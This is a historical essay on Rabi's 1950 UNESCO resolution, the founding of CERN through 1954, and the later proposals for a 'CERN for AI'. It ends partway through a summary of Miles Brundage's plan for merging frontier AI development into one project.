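# Rabi's 1950 UNESCO Resolution, the Founding of CERN, and the Idea of a "CERN for AI"

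## What did Rabi propose at Florence in 1950, and why?

In June 1950, Isidor Isaac Rabi proposed a resolution on regional research laboratories at a meeting in Florence of the General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Rabi was a Nobel laureate in physics at Columbia University and a member of the American delegation. The conference adopted his resolution, and CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, has its origins in that meeting. CERN is a particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, funded jointly by a group of mostly European governments. It was legally established on 29 September 1954 with twelve member states, some of which had been at war with one another less than ten years before.

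Politicians have long drawn lessons from CERN's founding. According to Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), Carlos Moedas, a former European commissioner for research, traced all of European science diplomacy back to it. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and the European Commission have called for a "CERN for AI", a phrase that covers several quite different institutions.

### European physics after the war

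In the 1930s Denmark, France, Germany and Italy were leaders in nuclear physics. The war cut them off from the field just as it began to advance faster. Afterwards, according to Petitjean's *Cool heads in the cold war* (2006), the United States and Britain kept nuclear research largely to themselves. Europe was also losing physicists. Italy alone lost Bruno Rossi, Gian Carlo Wick and Giuseppe Cocconi. Their departure deeply affected Edoardo Amaldi, one of the leading physicists who stayed, according to a family recollection in CERN Courier's *Edoardo Amaldi and the birth of Big Science*. He came to see a European laboratory as a way to bring them back.

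The work they had left for needed accelerators. An accelerator uses electric fields to drive particles such as protons to high energies, while magnets hold them on course, and physicists study what the collisions produce. In a cyclotron the particles spiral outward between the poles of a large magnet and get a push on each half-turn. More energy generally meant a bigger magnet and a higher cost. In 1947 an improved cyclotron in California began to produce many discoveries, and by about 1950 it was plain that no single European country would pay to keep up, according to the physicist Lew Kowarski, who took part in planning CERN and later wrote its first official history, *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961).

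A reactor, then called a "pile", sustains nuclear fission in a controlled chain reaction. The heat can drive a power station, and the reactor can also make plutonium for bombs. Accelerators for particle physics had no such direct use, but in 1950 few people outside the field distinguished between the two kinds of machine. The historian of science John Krige writes that high-energy physics had not yet split off from nuclear research. To speak of physics, he writes in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004), was "to conjure up the civilian and military atom", and with it state secrets and limits on who could travel and what they could tell each other. Those limits applied among the Europeans as well as between America and its allies.

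In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, ending the near monopoly that secrecy had served to protect. Washington became more willing to share information with its allies, but in early 1950 European ministers could not know how much it would share.

### Talk before Florence

In 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to bring atomic energy under international control. It failed, but it brought physicists and diplomats together daily. Kowarski traces the idea of an intergovernmental laboratory to private talks there, and names the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers, the French physicist Pierre Auger and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, among the earliest to explore it. François de Rose, the French diplomat on the commission, recalled Oppenheimer saying that American physicists had learned nearly everything they knew in Europe. Oppenheimer argued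 that research would soon cost more than any one European country could afford, so the Europeans would have to pool their resources, and that it would be unhealthy if they had to go to the United States or the Soviet Union to do fundamental physics.

De Rose and Francis Perrin, another French physicist, then toured European capitals to gauge support for the idea. How the tour went is uncertain, because de Rose gave two conflicting accounts of it in 2004. In de Rose (2004), in *Origins*, the visits begin early in 1950, and Amaldi in Italy, Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and Paul Scherrer in Switzerland respond well, while other capitals are cooler. In a 2004 interview that CERN has republished, the tour takes place in 1949 and fails. The interview is more useful on the reasons for the resistance. Scientists feared that a big centre would take money from their own laboratories. Governments associated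 "atomic research" with the bomb and worried that the Americans would object, a worry that only the Americans could settle. Physicists outside France were also hesitant because the head of the French atomic energy commission, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a prominent Communist.

The first public call came in December 1949 in Lausanne, at a European Cultural Conference of about 150 delegates associated with the European Movement, which campaigned for a united Europe. Louis de Broglie, the French Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum theory, could not attend, so Raoul Dautry, the administrator of the French atomic energy commission, read out his message.

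Kowarski prints de Broglie's message in full, in French. De Broglie argued that science was branching too fast for national organisations to coordinate it. Since people were already talking of a union of European peoples, he proposed a laboratory or institution that would work in some sense outside and above the participating nations. Because many states would pay for it, it could take on tasks too large for national laboratories. He cited a small precedent, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures at Sèvres, which dealt only with the science of measurement. He thought the state of the world ruled out such centres on a global scale, so Europe should start with its own. He also thought cooperation would come more easily in science than in other fields, because national and material interests weighed less there, and that it could then serve as an example for them.

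The message does not mention nuclear physics. De Broglie declined to set a programme, and physics appears only in a list, with medicine and radio-electricity, of fields whose needs differ. Kowarski found this curious. CERN's short history, *Origins*, calls the message "the first official proposal for the creation of a European laboratory", which is fair if "laboratory" is not taken to mean a nuclear one. The nuclear proposal came from others at the same meeting. According to a New York Times report preserved in Today in Science History's *An Atom Institute Urged for Europe*, Dautry told the delegates that no single country could bring Europe up to American standards in atomic research, and the conference recommended a European institute of nuclear physics.

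The conference's resolution stressed the peaceful side of nuclear science, which Kowarski saw as the first sign of a dilemma. Atomic energy made governments willing to spend, but it also made them secretive and inclined to work alone.

Meanwhile, a committee of experts met at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in August 1949 and recommended that UNESCO set up international laboratories, as did a committee of the US National Research Council. Physics Today's *One Scientific World* (1949) reported that they strongly suggested a computation centre. So when Rabi arrived in Florence in June 1950, people were already discussing both a European nuclear laboratory and a UNESCO laboratory, and the two ideas had different backers.

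### What the resolution authorised

The General Conference adopted Rabi's text as Resolution 2.21, a single long sentence that gives powers to the Director-General of UNESCO.

The resolution's opening clause authorises the Director-General to "assist and encourage the formation and organization of regional research centres and laboratories". UNESCO could therefore help states that wished to found or run a laboratory, but was not to do so itself. The purpose was to increase collaboration among scientists in the search for new knowledge and make it more fruitful. The help was limited to fields where "the effort of any one country in the region is insufficient", so a laboratory that one country could build alone would not qualify.

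Under the remaining clauses, the Director-General was to find out what regional centres the member states needed and could support, make initial surveys of cost and location, and help draw up programmes. This was all preparatory work, and the resolution set no date by which it had to lead to a laboratory.

The text does not mention physics, Europe, accelerators, a site or a list of members. Kowarski notes that the statement in Florence, like de Broglie's message, left the field of research open, although Rabi and Amaldi had discussed high-energy physics on the eve of it. Because the text was general, delegates from outside Europe could vote for it, and it did not rule out the computing centre or the other candidates. UNESCO could also avoid declaring an interest in nuclear research, which the United Nations had assigned to the Security Council. Kowarski does not say whether any of these advantages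 influenced Rabi.

In the copy that Kowarski appended to the 1961 history, the resolution ends with the Director-General helping to formulate programmes, "contributing to the cost of construction or of maintenance" out of UNESCO's regular budget. This copy has most likely lost a word such as "without", because two reports from the summer of 1950 contradict it. Rabi emphasised on 7 June that UNESCO should not pay for building or upkeep from its regular budget, according to the New York Times dispatch transcribed in Today in Science History's *Prof. Rabi of U. S. at Unesco Parley Asks Setting Up*. In August, Physics Today repeated the point and added that the participating nations were to finance the laboratory jointly. *UNESCO and Atomic Energy*, an article by UNESCO's press division published by the IAEA, quotes the opening of the resolution in the same words as Kowarski's copy but stops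 before the budget clause, so it doesn't show whether a word is missing.

### What Rabi asked for on 7 June

Rabi was far more specific than the resolution, both in the session and to reporters afterwards. He said the first regional centre should be a physics laboratory in Western Europe. He told the conference of "a large instrument at a suitable place on the continent of Europe", and explained after the session that he meant a cyclotron like those at Columbia, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Cornell. He said that Belgian, Dutch, French, Italian, Swiss and West German scientists, many of whom he had already talked to, would support the project. Krige reports that the press release on the proposal also mentioned biology and computing, with accelerator physics as the first priority.

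Rabi argued for starting in Europe because it was the cradle of science and its experts now had no facilities. He also argued that if the laboratory succeeded, its organisation could serve as a model in other fields, and UNESCO would have a visible result of its work as a "catalytic agent".

Rabi wanted about $5,000 from UNESCO to choose a site and obtain construction estimates. Delegates guessed that the laboratory itself would cost more than $3 million. George Thomson, a British physicist, proposed building it with "counterpart funds" from the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe. These were funds that recipient governments had set aside in their own currencies to match the aid. Rabi later asked about money at the plan's Paris office but got none. Italy, Switzerland, Brazil and the Netherlands spoke warmly in favour of the laboratory, and some delegates already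 thought Switzerland was the ideal place for it. The programme committee nonetheless approved only the general text.

Rabi modelled the organisation's form on Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Nine universities on the American east coast, including Columbia, had sponsored Brookhaven so they could share equipment that none of them could manage alone. Rabi liked to describe the European laboratory as Brookhaven with governments in place of universities.

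The comparison with Brookhaven misled people at first. Brookhaven was building the Cosmotron, an accelerator designed to give protons an energy of three billion electronvolts, but it was also about to start up a research reactor, and many Europeans thought Rabi was offering them both. Krige is emphatic that Rabi did not want a reactor in the European laboratory. The lesson of Brookhaven was that rival institutions could run one big machine together. The analogy was bolder than it sounds, since the nine universities shared one government and one set of secrecy laws, while the European states had no common authority over them.

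### American motives

Rabi, an American delegate, had personal reasons to press for a laboratory that the United States would not join. Like many American physicists of his generation, he had trained in Europe, in his case in Otto Stern's laboratory in Hamburg, and the ruin of European science after the war shocked him. But he spoke in Florence as a member of a government delegation, and the State Department had authorised the proposal. Krige's account describes what the department stood to gain.

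The background to Rabi's proposal begins with Germany. The Allies had begun the occupation by dismantling German laboratories, and a control law of April 1946 banned applied nuclear physics and the building of reactors. German physicists could not restart their only cyclotron until 1947, and in August 1948 the American military government refused to let a group in Göttingen order a small electron accelerator from Siemens. By then, however, American policy had begun to change. The Marshall Plan, announced in June 1947, rested on the view that Western Europe could neither recover nor resist Communism without German industry and German science. The answer to the risk of reviving German militarism was to tie the country into European institutions that limited every member's freedom of action.

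On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed such an institution, a supranational authority over coal and steel production. A month later in Florence, Rabi named West Germany, which was not yet a member of UNESCO, among the countries that might share the laboratory. German physicists could return to the front of their field there, but only in research with no military purpose.

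This part of the argument is well supported. The newspaper report of 7 June mentions West Germany, and the proposal's fit with American policy is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the State Department had approved it. Rabi also knew the subject, having sat on the panel whose recommendations led to the control law of 1946.

America also had an interest in European discoveries. A State Department panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, with Rabi as a member, reported in May 1950 that America's proven strength lay in applying science. American technology therefore drew on basic research in Europe. That research became more important in 1950, because President Truman had decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb and physicists were leaving accelerators for weapons work. Edward Teller, who championed the bomb, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on military projects. Rabi told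 the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, whose laboratory was turning to the new weapon, that it was good "to see the first team back in". If Europeans carried on with unclassified high-energy physics, the Americans could read the results. This is a sound account of American interests, but it is an inference that Rabi had it in mind in Florence, since Krige quotes no remark of his that links the bomb programme to the European laboratory.

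Intelligence gathering is the weakest motive on the list. A laboratory where the best European physicists talked freely would let visiting Americans learn what everyone was working on, and perhaps something about Soviet abilities. The Berkner report did value scientific exchange for this reason, and there was cause for worry because the French atomic energy commission included Communists and there were fears of leaks to Moscow. Yet Krige claims only that CERN "could serve" this purpose and admits that the idea may sound conspiratorial. According to Physics Today's August 1950 summary of the Berkner report, the scientists whom the panel wanted to post to American embassies were to connect American and foreign colleagues, not simply to be "listening posts". That wording doesn't rule out intelligence gathering, but it suggests that intelligence was a side benefit of contacts the panel wanted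 anyway.

Rabi's own explanations were loftier. The press release included the phrase "creative work on behalf of peace", and Rabi insisted for the rest of his life that European unity had been a main aim. At CERN's thirtieth anniversary in 1984, he said that the existence of the bomb had done much to make the laboratory possible, and asked its scientists to be guardians of European unity. Herwig Schopper, the director-general who had invited him to speak, concluded that Rabi thought of CERN as a peaceful compensation for the bomb. A speech given thirty-four years later is weak evidence of Rabi's motives in 1950, but nothing in it conflicts with the State Department's aims, since American policy was to support a peaceful and united Western Europe that included Germany.

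### The "father of CERN"

Krige (2005), in *Isidor I Rabi and CERN*, introduces Rabi as the acknowledged "father of CERN". Europeans, among them Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, gave him the title even though Europeans had been proposing such a laboratory for months. Krige explains that they had feared the United States would stand in the way of a physics laboratory in Western Europe, and took Rabi's speech as a sign that it would not. Petitjean goes further and says that Rabi announced in Florence that America could no longer keep absolute secrecy after the Soviet test and was ready to help. The New York Times dispatch contains no such announcement, so Krige's version, in which the Europeans drew their own conclusion from the speech, is safer.

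Schopper (2005) objected to the emphasis in a letter to Physics Today, *Cern's Early History Revisited*. He granted that Florence was an important milestone but held that Rabi's declaration "essentially summarized" two earlier efforts, one by physicists such as Amaldi, Auger, Kowarski and Perrin, and a political one driven by the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont. De Rougemont had told Schopper that he considered himself one of the founding fathers and had documents to prove it. Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, replied that the article was about Rabi's foreign policy agenda, above all the inclusion of West Germany in a laboratory without a reactor, and not about credit. He added that he and Schopper saw the roles of de Rougemont and Amaldi very differently.

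Schopper is right about the order of events. Before Rabi spoke, Oppenheimer had privately argued for pooling resources, de Broglie had asked for a European laboratory, and the Lausanne conference had asked for a nuclear one. CERN's own account describes Florence as "a further push", but the people already campaigning for a laboratory considered it an important one. De Rose called the speech a turning point, even though he had every reason to stress the French role and said that Rabi more or less repeated in public what Oppenheimer had said in private. The argument carried more weight once an official American delegate had made it before an assembly of governments.

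Rabi contributed public American consent and a mandate for UNESCO to begin the preparatory work. "Father" is therefore the wrong word for Rabi if it means the person who had the idea. Rabi did not claim much more than that, and stepped back because the rest was to be a European affair. "With the adoption of this resolution, I bowed out," Rabi later said. The preparatory work fell to Auger, who ran UNESCO's natural sciences department and now had the authority to act, but not the money for a serious study of the project.

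## How did the resolution become a working laboratory by 1954?

Auger knew most of the people he would need. He had done nuclear research in Canada during the war, helped direct the French atomic energy commission, and run higher education at the French education ministry. He had also worked with Rabi and Amaldi in the United Nations talks on atomic energy, as Petitjean recounts. In September 1950 Amaldi, then a vice-president of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics, urged its executive committee to consider how to carry out the Florence resolution. The union endorsed the project, and Auger could start looking for funds.

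### The first $10,000

The funds came through Denis de Rougemont, a Swiss writer who had campaigned for a united Europe since the war. In a text quoted by Shells and Pebbles, he wrote that he had seen as early as 1946 that European union and the control of nuclear energy should be linked. The European Centre for Culture, which he directed, opened in Geneva on 7 October 1950, according to CVCE's *The European Centre for Culture*. On 12 December he chaired a meeting there of physicists and science administrators, including Auger and Kramers.

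Gustavo Colonnetti, the president of the Italian research council, pledged two million lire at the meeting. That was about $3,125, according to Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1951), which added that France was considering two million francs, or about $5,555. A Belgian contribution brought the total to about $10,000, twice what Rabi had wanted from UNESCO for the first surveys. The Florence resolution had left open which field the laboratory would study, and the participants settled this by calling for a large particle accelerator for high-energy research.

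### Why an accelerator and no reactor

A reactor had been a real possibility. The French were promoting one, according to Krige's reply to Schopper. Kowarski, who directed the French reactor programme, had sketched a European version of Brookhaven for the diplomat François de Rose in 1949. He later conceded to Weiner (1971), in *Lew Kowarski*, that the physicists' claim to have nothing to do with uranium was truer of Auger's plan than of his own sketch.

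Rabi objected to a shared reactor because, Krige writes, he expected national interests to overwhelm any wish to pool resources. Reactors led to atomic power, and each country would want to keep what it learned for its own industry. Each also hoped for a privileged arrangement with the United States on atomic matters, and would hesitate to risk it for its neighbours. The shared equipment therefore had to help European physics recover without directly adding to any member's industrial or military strength. A reactor would also have excluded the Germans, whom Allied law still barred from building one.

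Kowarski started from a dilemma he saw in the Lausanne resolution, between public money and secrecy. He wrote that the solution was to choose a field separate from uranium fission but close enough to it that success would benefit the national programmes. High-energy physics met both conditions. It dealt with particles such as mesons, which are short-lived products of violent collisions and have no part in running a reactor.

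Kowarski was blunter with Weiner, saying that public money went to anything that shared in the prestige of Hiroshima. When physicists insisted that their accelerator had nothing to do with bombs, politicians assumed that they were obliged to say so, and the physicists saw that the misunderstanding might help them. Kowarski once proposed a new name for the field, meaning roughly "beyond the atom", but his colleagues thought it sounded like metaphysics. He suspected that the word "nuclear" stayed partly because it kept the connection to bombs vague.

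Rabi's argument explains why governments could share the machine, while Kowarski's explains why they would pay for it. Kowarski's is less comfortable because it means some of CERN's early support rested on a mistake about the laboratory's purpose. He was recalling events from twenty years earlier, but he had no obvious reason to invent a story that flattered neither the scientists nor the politicians.

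### Auger's consultants

Early in 1951 Auger set up a small office at UNESCO, with Jean Mussard as secretary and one resident technical expert. He then recruited a board of consultants in a way that Kowarski called deliberately unorthodox. Normally the states that might join a scientific organisation would first appoint official experts to speak for their governments. Auger chose the physicists himself, and they reported to him. He made sure they could convey opinion in their own countries, but they had no instructions to defend. Kowarski told Weiner that he had advised Auger to look for people who were both eminent and helpful, two groups that only partly overlapped.

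Amaldi helped Auger choose. He had gone to Berkeley in 1936 to learn about cyclotrons from Lawrence, and had tried to build one in Italy in 1942. His son Ugo told CERN Courier that a conversation with the British physicist John Cockcroft in 1946 first got Amaldi thinking about a European laboratory. According to a letter by Sameen Ahmed Khan, printed beside Schopper's in Physics Today, Amaldi's group in Rome studied the energy and cost of possible accelerators in 1949. Amaldi was also corresponding with Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian physicist at Columbia, who mentioned the idea to Rabi. A few days before the Florence speech, Rabi came to Rome and discussed it with Amaldi. These details come from Amaldi's son and from a letter written to support Amaldi's claim, though Kowarski also records the talk with Rabi.

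The consultants first met in Paris in May 1951. They came from eight countries, including Britain but not Germany. Kowarski explained to Weiner that Germany had no atomic energy commission to work through, and that the consultants knew one another mostly from wartime projects or from America. Heisenberg joined later, and by June 1952 he was presenting the scientific programme.

The board decided to build two machines. One was to be an accelerator second to none in the world, which would take years. The other would be smaller and more conventional, so that Europeans could begin experiments early and the partners would stay together in the meantime. Kowarski said that the smaller machine was his idea, though he admitted that no record of this survived. He had wanted an electron synchrotron, which was small and quick to build. Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research establishment at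 Harwell, insisted on a synchrocyclotron, a cyclotron that adjusts the timing of its electric pushes as the protons approach the speed of light. The board chose the synchrocyclotron, which was a much better machine but cost perhaps ten times as much. It started up in 1957, only about two years before the large accelerator, and Kowarski came to think that this lead was too short to have justified building it.

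The board also decided to ask governments first for a provisional organisation to draw up plans and a budget, rather than for a laboratory straight away. This work would take 12 to 18 months and cost $200,000 to $250,000, which would pay for some of the best experts in Europe, part-time if necessary. Every member state would be free to use the drawings and estimates. A government could join at little risk. The consultants expected that once officials were meeting regularly, their differences would shrink and they would move on to larger commitments almost without noticing.

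### The plan from Britain and Copenhagen

Some eminent physicists doubted that Europe should build a laboratory from nothing. Britain favoured a much more modest annex to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. UNESCO's General Conference preferred Auger's project in July 1951, but the consultants were still considering this Anglo-Danish plan in October and December. British physicists believed they were ahead of the rest of Europe and found Auger's scheme scientifically vague. Petitjean reports that Herbert Skinner of Liverpool, whose university had its own large accelerator, called it one of those "high-flown and crazy ideas which emanate from UNESCO".

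Opinion did not divide neatly by country. Kramers, one of the first to explore the idea of a European laboratory, now preferred to coordinate existing ones. CERN Courier counts James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, among the sceptics, but Kowarski remembered him as a supporter who worried about British interests. Cockcroft and Patrick Blackett were firmly in favour.

Kowarski told Weiner that Bohr's staff in Copenhagen feared their institute would lose its fame and funding when Bohr reached retirement age in 1955. European money could help them attract a distinguished successor, and they had Kramers in mind. By his account, they saw the new organisation mainly as a fund for existing institutes, and the big machines as a side matter that could go elsewhere. Kowarski exempted Bohr from this criticism. But Kowarski was a partisan in the dispute, and the Danish plan had a sound argument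 behind it. Theorists needed no accelerator, and Copenhagen could start training people at once, while a new laboratory would have nothing to experiment with for years.

The compromise drew on that argument. Auger and Amaldi kept the new laboratory and both machines, while Bohr's institute temporarily housed CERN's theoretical work. Denmark contributed the use of the institute to the provisional organisation. The theorists moved to Geneva in 1957.

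### The provisional council

François de Rose chaired the intergovernmental conference that opened in Paris in December 1951. Kowarski told Weiner that on the evening before de Rose's election, he met Amaldi, Cornelis Bakker of the Netherlands, Odd Dahl of Norway and Peter Preiswerk of Switzerland in a hotel room, and they settled on de Rose. Each then talked to his own country's delegates, he said. Time reported that twelve European nations attended and that Britain offered the use of its new synchrocyclotron at Liverpool.

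No Soviet-bloc state took part, and the sources disagree about why. Kowarski writes that UNESCO invited all its European members but that those in Eastern Europe did not respond. He named Poland and Czechoslovakia to Weiner. Petitjean says that Eastern European countries had been explicitly excluded since the Geneva meeting of December 1950. Both accounts could be true if the organisers planned a Western laboratory from that meeting on and UNESCO later sent its invitations as a formality, but neither author says so. Communist Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow, did join.

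On 15 February 1952 nine governments signed an agreement in Geneva that created a council to plan the laboratory. Belgium and Norway signed that spring. The signatories cabled Rabi about the project he had "fathered" in Florence. CERN's published version of the cable reads, "Mother and child are doing well, and the doctors send you their greetings." The acronym CERN comes from the council's French name, Conseil Européen pour la Recherche Nucléaire.

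The agreement needed only five states and pledges worth $100,000 to come into force. West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia had signed without requiring ratification, and France and Sweden ratified by 2 May. West Germany promised $35,000, Italy $25,000, Yugoslavia $10,000 and France 25 million francs, about $70,000 at the rate Physics Today had used. The endowment totalled roughly one million Swiss francs, less than one per cent of what the laboratory would be expected to cost.

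The council met from 5 to 8 May and made Amaldi Secretary-General. He signed for the organisation, hired its staff, collected the contributions and presented the budget. He also had to coordinate four study groups that worked in different countries under part-time directors. Bakker led the synchrocyclotron group, Dahl the large accelerator group and Bohr the theory group. Kowarski's group planned everything else, from buildings and workshops to finance rules. All five men from the hotel room now held senior posts, with Preiswerk serving as Kowarski's deputy.

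Dahl's group had only a vague instruction to explore "the biggest machine in the world". In August 1952 Dahl and two colleagues visited Brookhaven just as physicists there were developing strong focusing, which arranges magnets to squeeze the beam alternately in one direction and the other. A narrower beam needs smaller magnets, so a higher energy was possible for the same money. The council had approved a proton synchrotron of at least 10 GeV (ten billion electronvolts). Dahl's group now began to design one of 20 to 30 GeV, using a principle no one had yet tried in a large machine.

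In October 1952 the groups presented their first budget, 120 million Swiss francs ($27.3 million) over seven years. By March 1953 they had raised it to 130 million, and the council took note of the new figure without formally approving it.

### Britain comes in

Britain did not join the provisional organisation but attended its meetings as an observer. It also made gifts, which Kowarski noticed were curiously equal to a regular member's contribution. Dahl appointed a British physicist, Frank Goward, as his deputy, so in practice Britain's position differed little from a member's.

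In December 1952 Amaldi went to London to seek a firmer commitment. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, dismissed CERN as another "European paper mill", and Amaldi, usually composed, lost his temper. According to CERN Courier, Cockcroft told him afterwards that he had been right to do so. In the family's account, the quarrel was the turning point. Kowarski's history does not mention it, but dates Britain's more active interest from the same visit. At the council's next meeting, in January 1953, Sir Ben Lockspeiser, head of the British government's research department, took a leading part in discussions of the permanent treaty and cost sharing. Britain signed the treaty that July (Hansard, 1953) and was the first state to ratify it.

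### The vote in Geneva

In October 1952 the council chose Geneva over sites offered by Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands and Longjumeau near Paris. According to CERN's *Where to build?*, Geneva was central and already housed many international organisations, and Switzerland had been neutral in the war. The people of Geneva had not yet agreed to host the laboratory.

The local branch of the Communist Swiss Workers' Party collected 7,634 signatures for an initiative to keep the laboratory out. The party objected that the Soviet Union had no part in the project. Other opponents feared for Swiss neutrality, including William Rappard, who had himself helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva. *CERN: The boson finds a home*, a chapter on the laboratory's buildings, recounts that he asked whether Hitler would have respected Swiss territory if it had contained such an institute. Residents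 also worried about dangerous emissions and becoming a target for bombers, according to Archives de la commune de Meyrin's *1954 : le CERN s'installe à Meyrin* (2023). Supporters replied that the research would be neither military nor aimed at producing energy, and that Zurich already had small accelerators in the middle of the city. On 28 and 29 June 1953, voters backed the laboratory by 16,539 to 7,332, a 69 per cent majority.

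That answer was possible because the laboratory had no reactor. The answer was less effective in France, where Communist resistance was strongest. Kowarski told Weiner that critics there described the laboratory as a scientific branch office of the Pentagon, and he thought the campaign probably slowed ratification.

### From the Convention to September 1954

Nine states signed the CERN Convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, two days after the Geneva vote, and Switzerland, Denmark and Norway signed before the end of the year. (Petitjean's date of June 1954 is a mistake.) Under the treaty, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. The treaty also specifies both machines and their energies. Each state has one vote in the council, whatever it pays. From 1957 contributions were to follow national income,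 and no state would pay more than a quarter of the cost of the basic programme. Britain and France began with 23.84 per cent each, West Germany with 17.70 and Greece with 0.97. A member could stay out of any additional programme and pay nothing towards it, and could withhold information if it judged that sharing it would harm its security.

The Convention was harder to bring into force than the 1952 agreement. It required seven ratifications, including Switzerland's, from states that together paid at least 75 per cent of the budget. By 19 July 1954 seven states, including Switzerland, had ratified, but their shares came to less than 45 per cent. The total reached 75 per cent only when both France and West Germany deposited their ratifications on 29 September, as neither country's share would have been enough alone.

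In the fifteen months after the convention was signed, the council went ahead without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It set up a temporary centre in Geneva, hired an architect and called for new contributions at each session. Engineers left secure jobs, relying on what Kowarski called a "moral commitment". Amaldi worried that if parliaments delayed, the project would lose a building season to the winter. So, with the council president's approval, he had digging begin at Meyrin, outside Geneva, on 17 May 1954, before the organisation legally existed.

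When the Convention came into force, CERN had 120 staff, nearly half of them working on the proton synchrotron, and about 2,500 square metres of borrowed or temporary floor space. It had spent 3.7 million Swiss francs since May 1952 and had another 4.1 million available. The synchrocyclotron was ready for contracts. For eight days, until the permanent council first met, Amaldi alone was responsible for CERN. He declined to become Director-General, partly to return to his research in Rome and partly so that nobody would think he had done the work to get the post. Felix Bloch, a Swiss-American Nobel laureate, took the post instead.

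In 1954, CERN was a working organisation with a building site but no accelerator. Its proton synchrotron began operating in November 1959, before the similar machine at Brookhaven, whose physicists had invented strong focusing and shared it freely.

### Kowarski's three reasons

CERN already had several years of practical work behind it when it legally began. In 1961 Kowarski could find no earlier scientific organisation or later European venture that had done the same, and he attributed CERN's early start to three factors he called psychological.

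One factor was an ambitious and sharply defined goal. A huge machine excites some active minds more than "international togetherness" does, and Kowarski credited Auger with insisting on the largest and newest machine possible against more cautious advice. This is consistent with engineers moving to Geneva without a secure contract. But the goal was ambitious before it was sharply defined. In 1951 the British were complaining that the plan was vague, and much of the definition came after the visit to Brookhaven.

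Kowarski also pointed out that scientists had helped design the organisation at every stage, whereas other bodies had brought them in to work within a framework that administrators had already built. He argued that administrators know how to set up an institution, but only scientists know what it should do. The record supports his account, from Auger's consultants to the study groups. However, Kowarski was one of the scientists he was praising, and the consultants who designed the provisional organisation went on to fill nearly all its senior posts. De Rose, Lockspeiser and the Geneva politicians who campaigned for the site also made contributions that the physicists could not have made.

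His last reason was that even a very large project begins slowly, so a small budget and a modest legal agreement could support it while governments negotiated the full treaty. The dates and sums support this reason best. The 1952 agreement came into force in less than three months, while the Convention took fifteen, and CERN kept working in between by overlapping the two stages. This also put the members' money at risk. If France or West Germany had refused to ratify, the members might have been left with little more than a set of drawings and an excavated site. Kowarski called the decision to go ahead an act of faith and thought it had probably depended on the other two conditions.

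## What is meant by a "CERN for AI", and how is CERN's founding used to argue for one?

The phrase dates from 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed the idea at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. GCSP, a security policy centre in the city, considers this the idea's first public airing. By then CERN had confirmed the existence of the Higgs boson, the World Wide Web had been invented there, and people far outside physics knew it as the place where many countries ran one very expensive machine together. The AI idea comes from that reputation and not directly from Rabi's resolution. A scientist quoted at the head of Machinocene's *CERN for AI* looks "with envy" at CERN's thousands of researchers and billions of dollars, neither of which it had in 1950.

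European researchers took up the phrase quickly. CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories, has used it since 2018. Its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated computing infrastructure, along with research and "pre-competitive" development (work done before companies start to compete over products). Another group of scientists proposed ELLIS, an institute with major centres in several countries. Switzerland used the analogy for ICAIN, an international computing network, and the European Commission used it for an investment programme.

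As the label spread, its meaning became less clear. Wright complained in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that some proposals were vague and left it unclear whether they were meant to make AI safer or more capable. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. More have followed, including a Nobel laureate's August 2026 proposal for a European CERN devoted to AI, reported in Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026).

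### Four kinds of institution

The proposals are easier to tell apart by what the institution would do. In the most modest version, governments would jointly buy computing power for researchers to share. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, more than most universities can buy. In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) looked at what Europe's existing public supercomputers could offer AI research.

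A newer appeal comes from scientists who want to use AI as a tool in their own fields rather than study AI itself. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a dispute broke out over how the company had obtained and released it. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) called this a wake-up call and urged scientists to work together quickly on an institutional response.

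Other proposals would have the institution study how to make AI safe. In 2023 researchers in AI governance suggested an international "AI Safety Project" for this purpose. Chatham House used the CERN label in the same sense, pointing out that several countries had set up safety institutes but no single global institution researched safer AI.

The third kind would build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a "megaproject" that would centralise their training in one facility. A separate agency would monitor the rest of the world, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. The facility would share its models under the agency's supervision.

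Finally, existing developers might merge their efforts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came close to endorsing this at Davos in January 2026. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other large company agreed to one, Hassabis replied, "I think so." He then described an old dream that developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as they neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

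A company could support an institution that provides shared computers, since that would leave its business alone, and still oppose one that requires a merger, since that would end its independence. The number of people who have called for a "CERN for AI" is therefore a poor measure of support for any one design.

### Brundage's merger

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gives a detailed plan for a merger in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in a civilian project that would in time become the world's leading developer of AI.

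Brundage expects AI to become far more intelligent than people and thinks it could threaten everyone, so he argues that everyone should share in the benefits and that the project should answer to all of humanity. He also sees practical advantages in a single project. At present, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each work for only one developer, which may not be the one with the most advanced AI. Companies at similar levels also have to keep racing, while a single project with a long lead could slow down when it ran into a safety problem without being overtaken by a small rival that cut corners.

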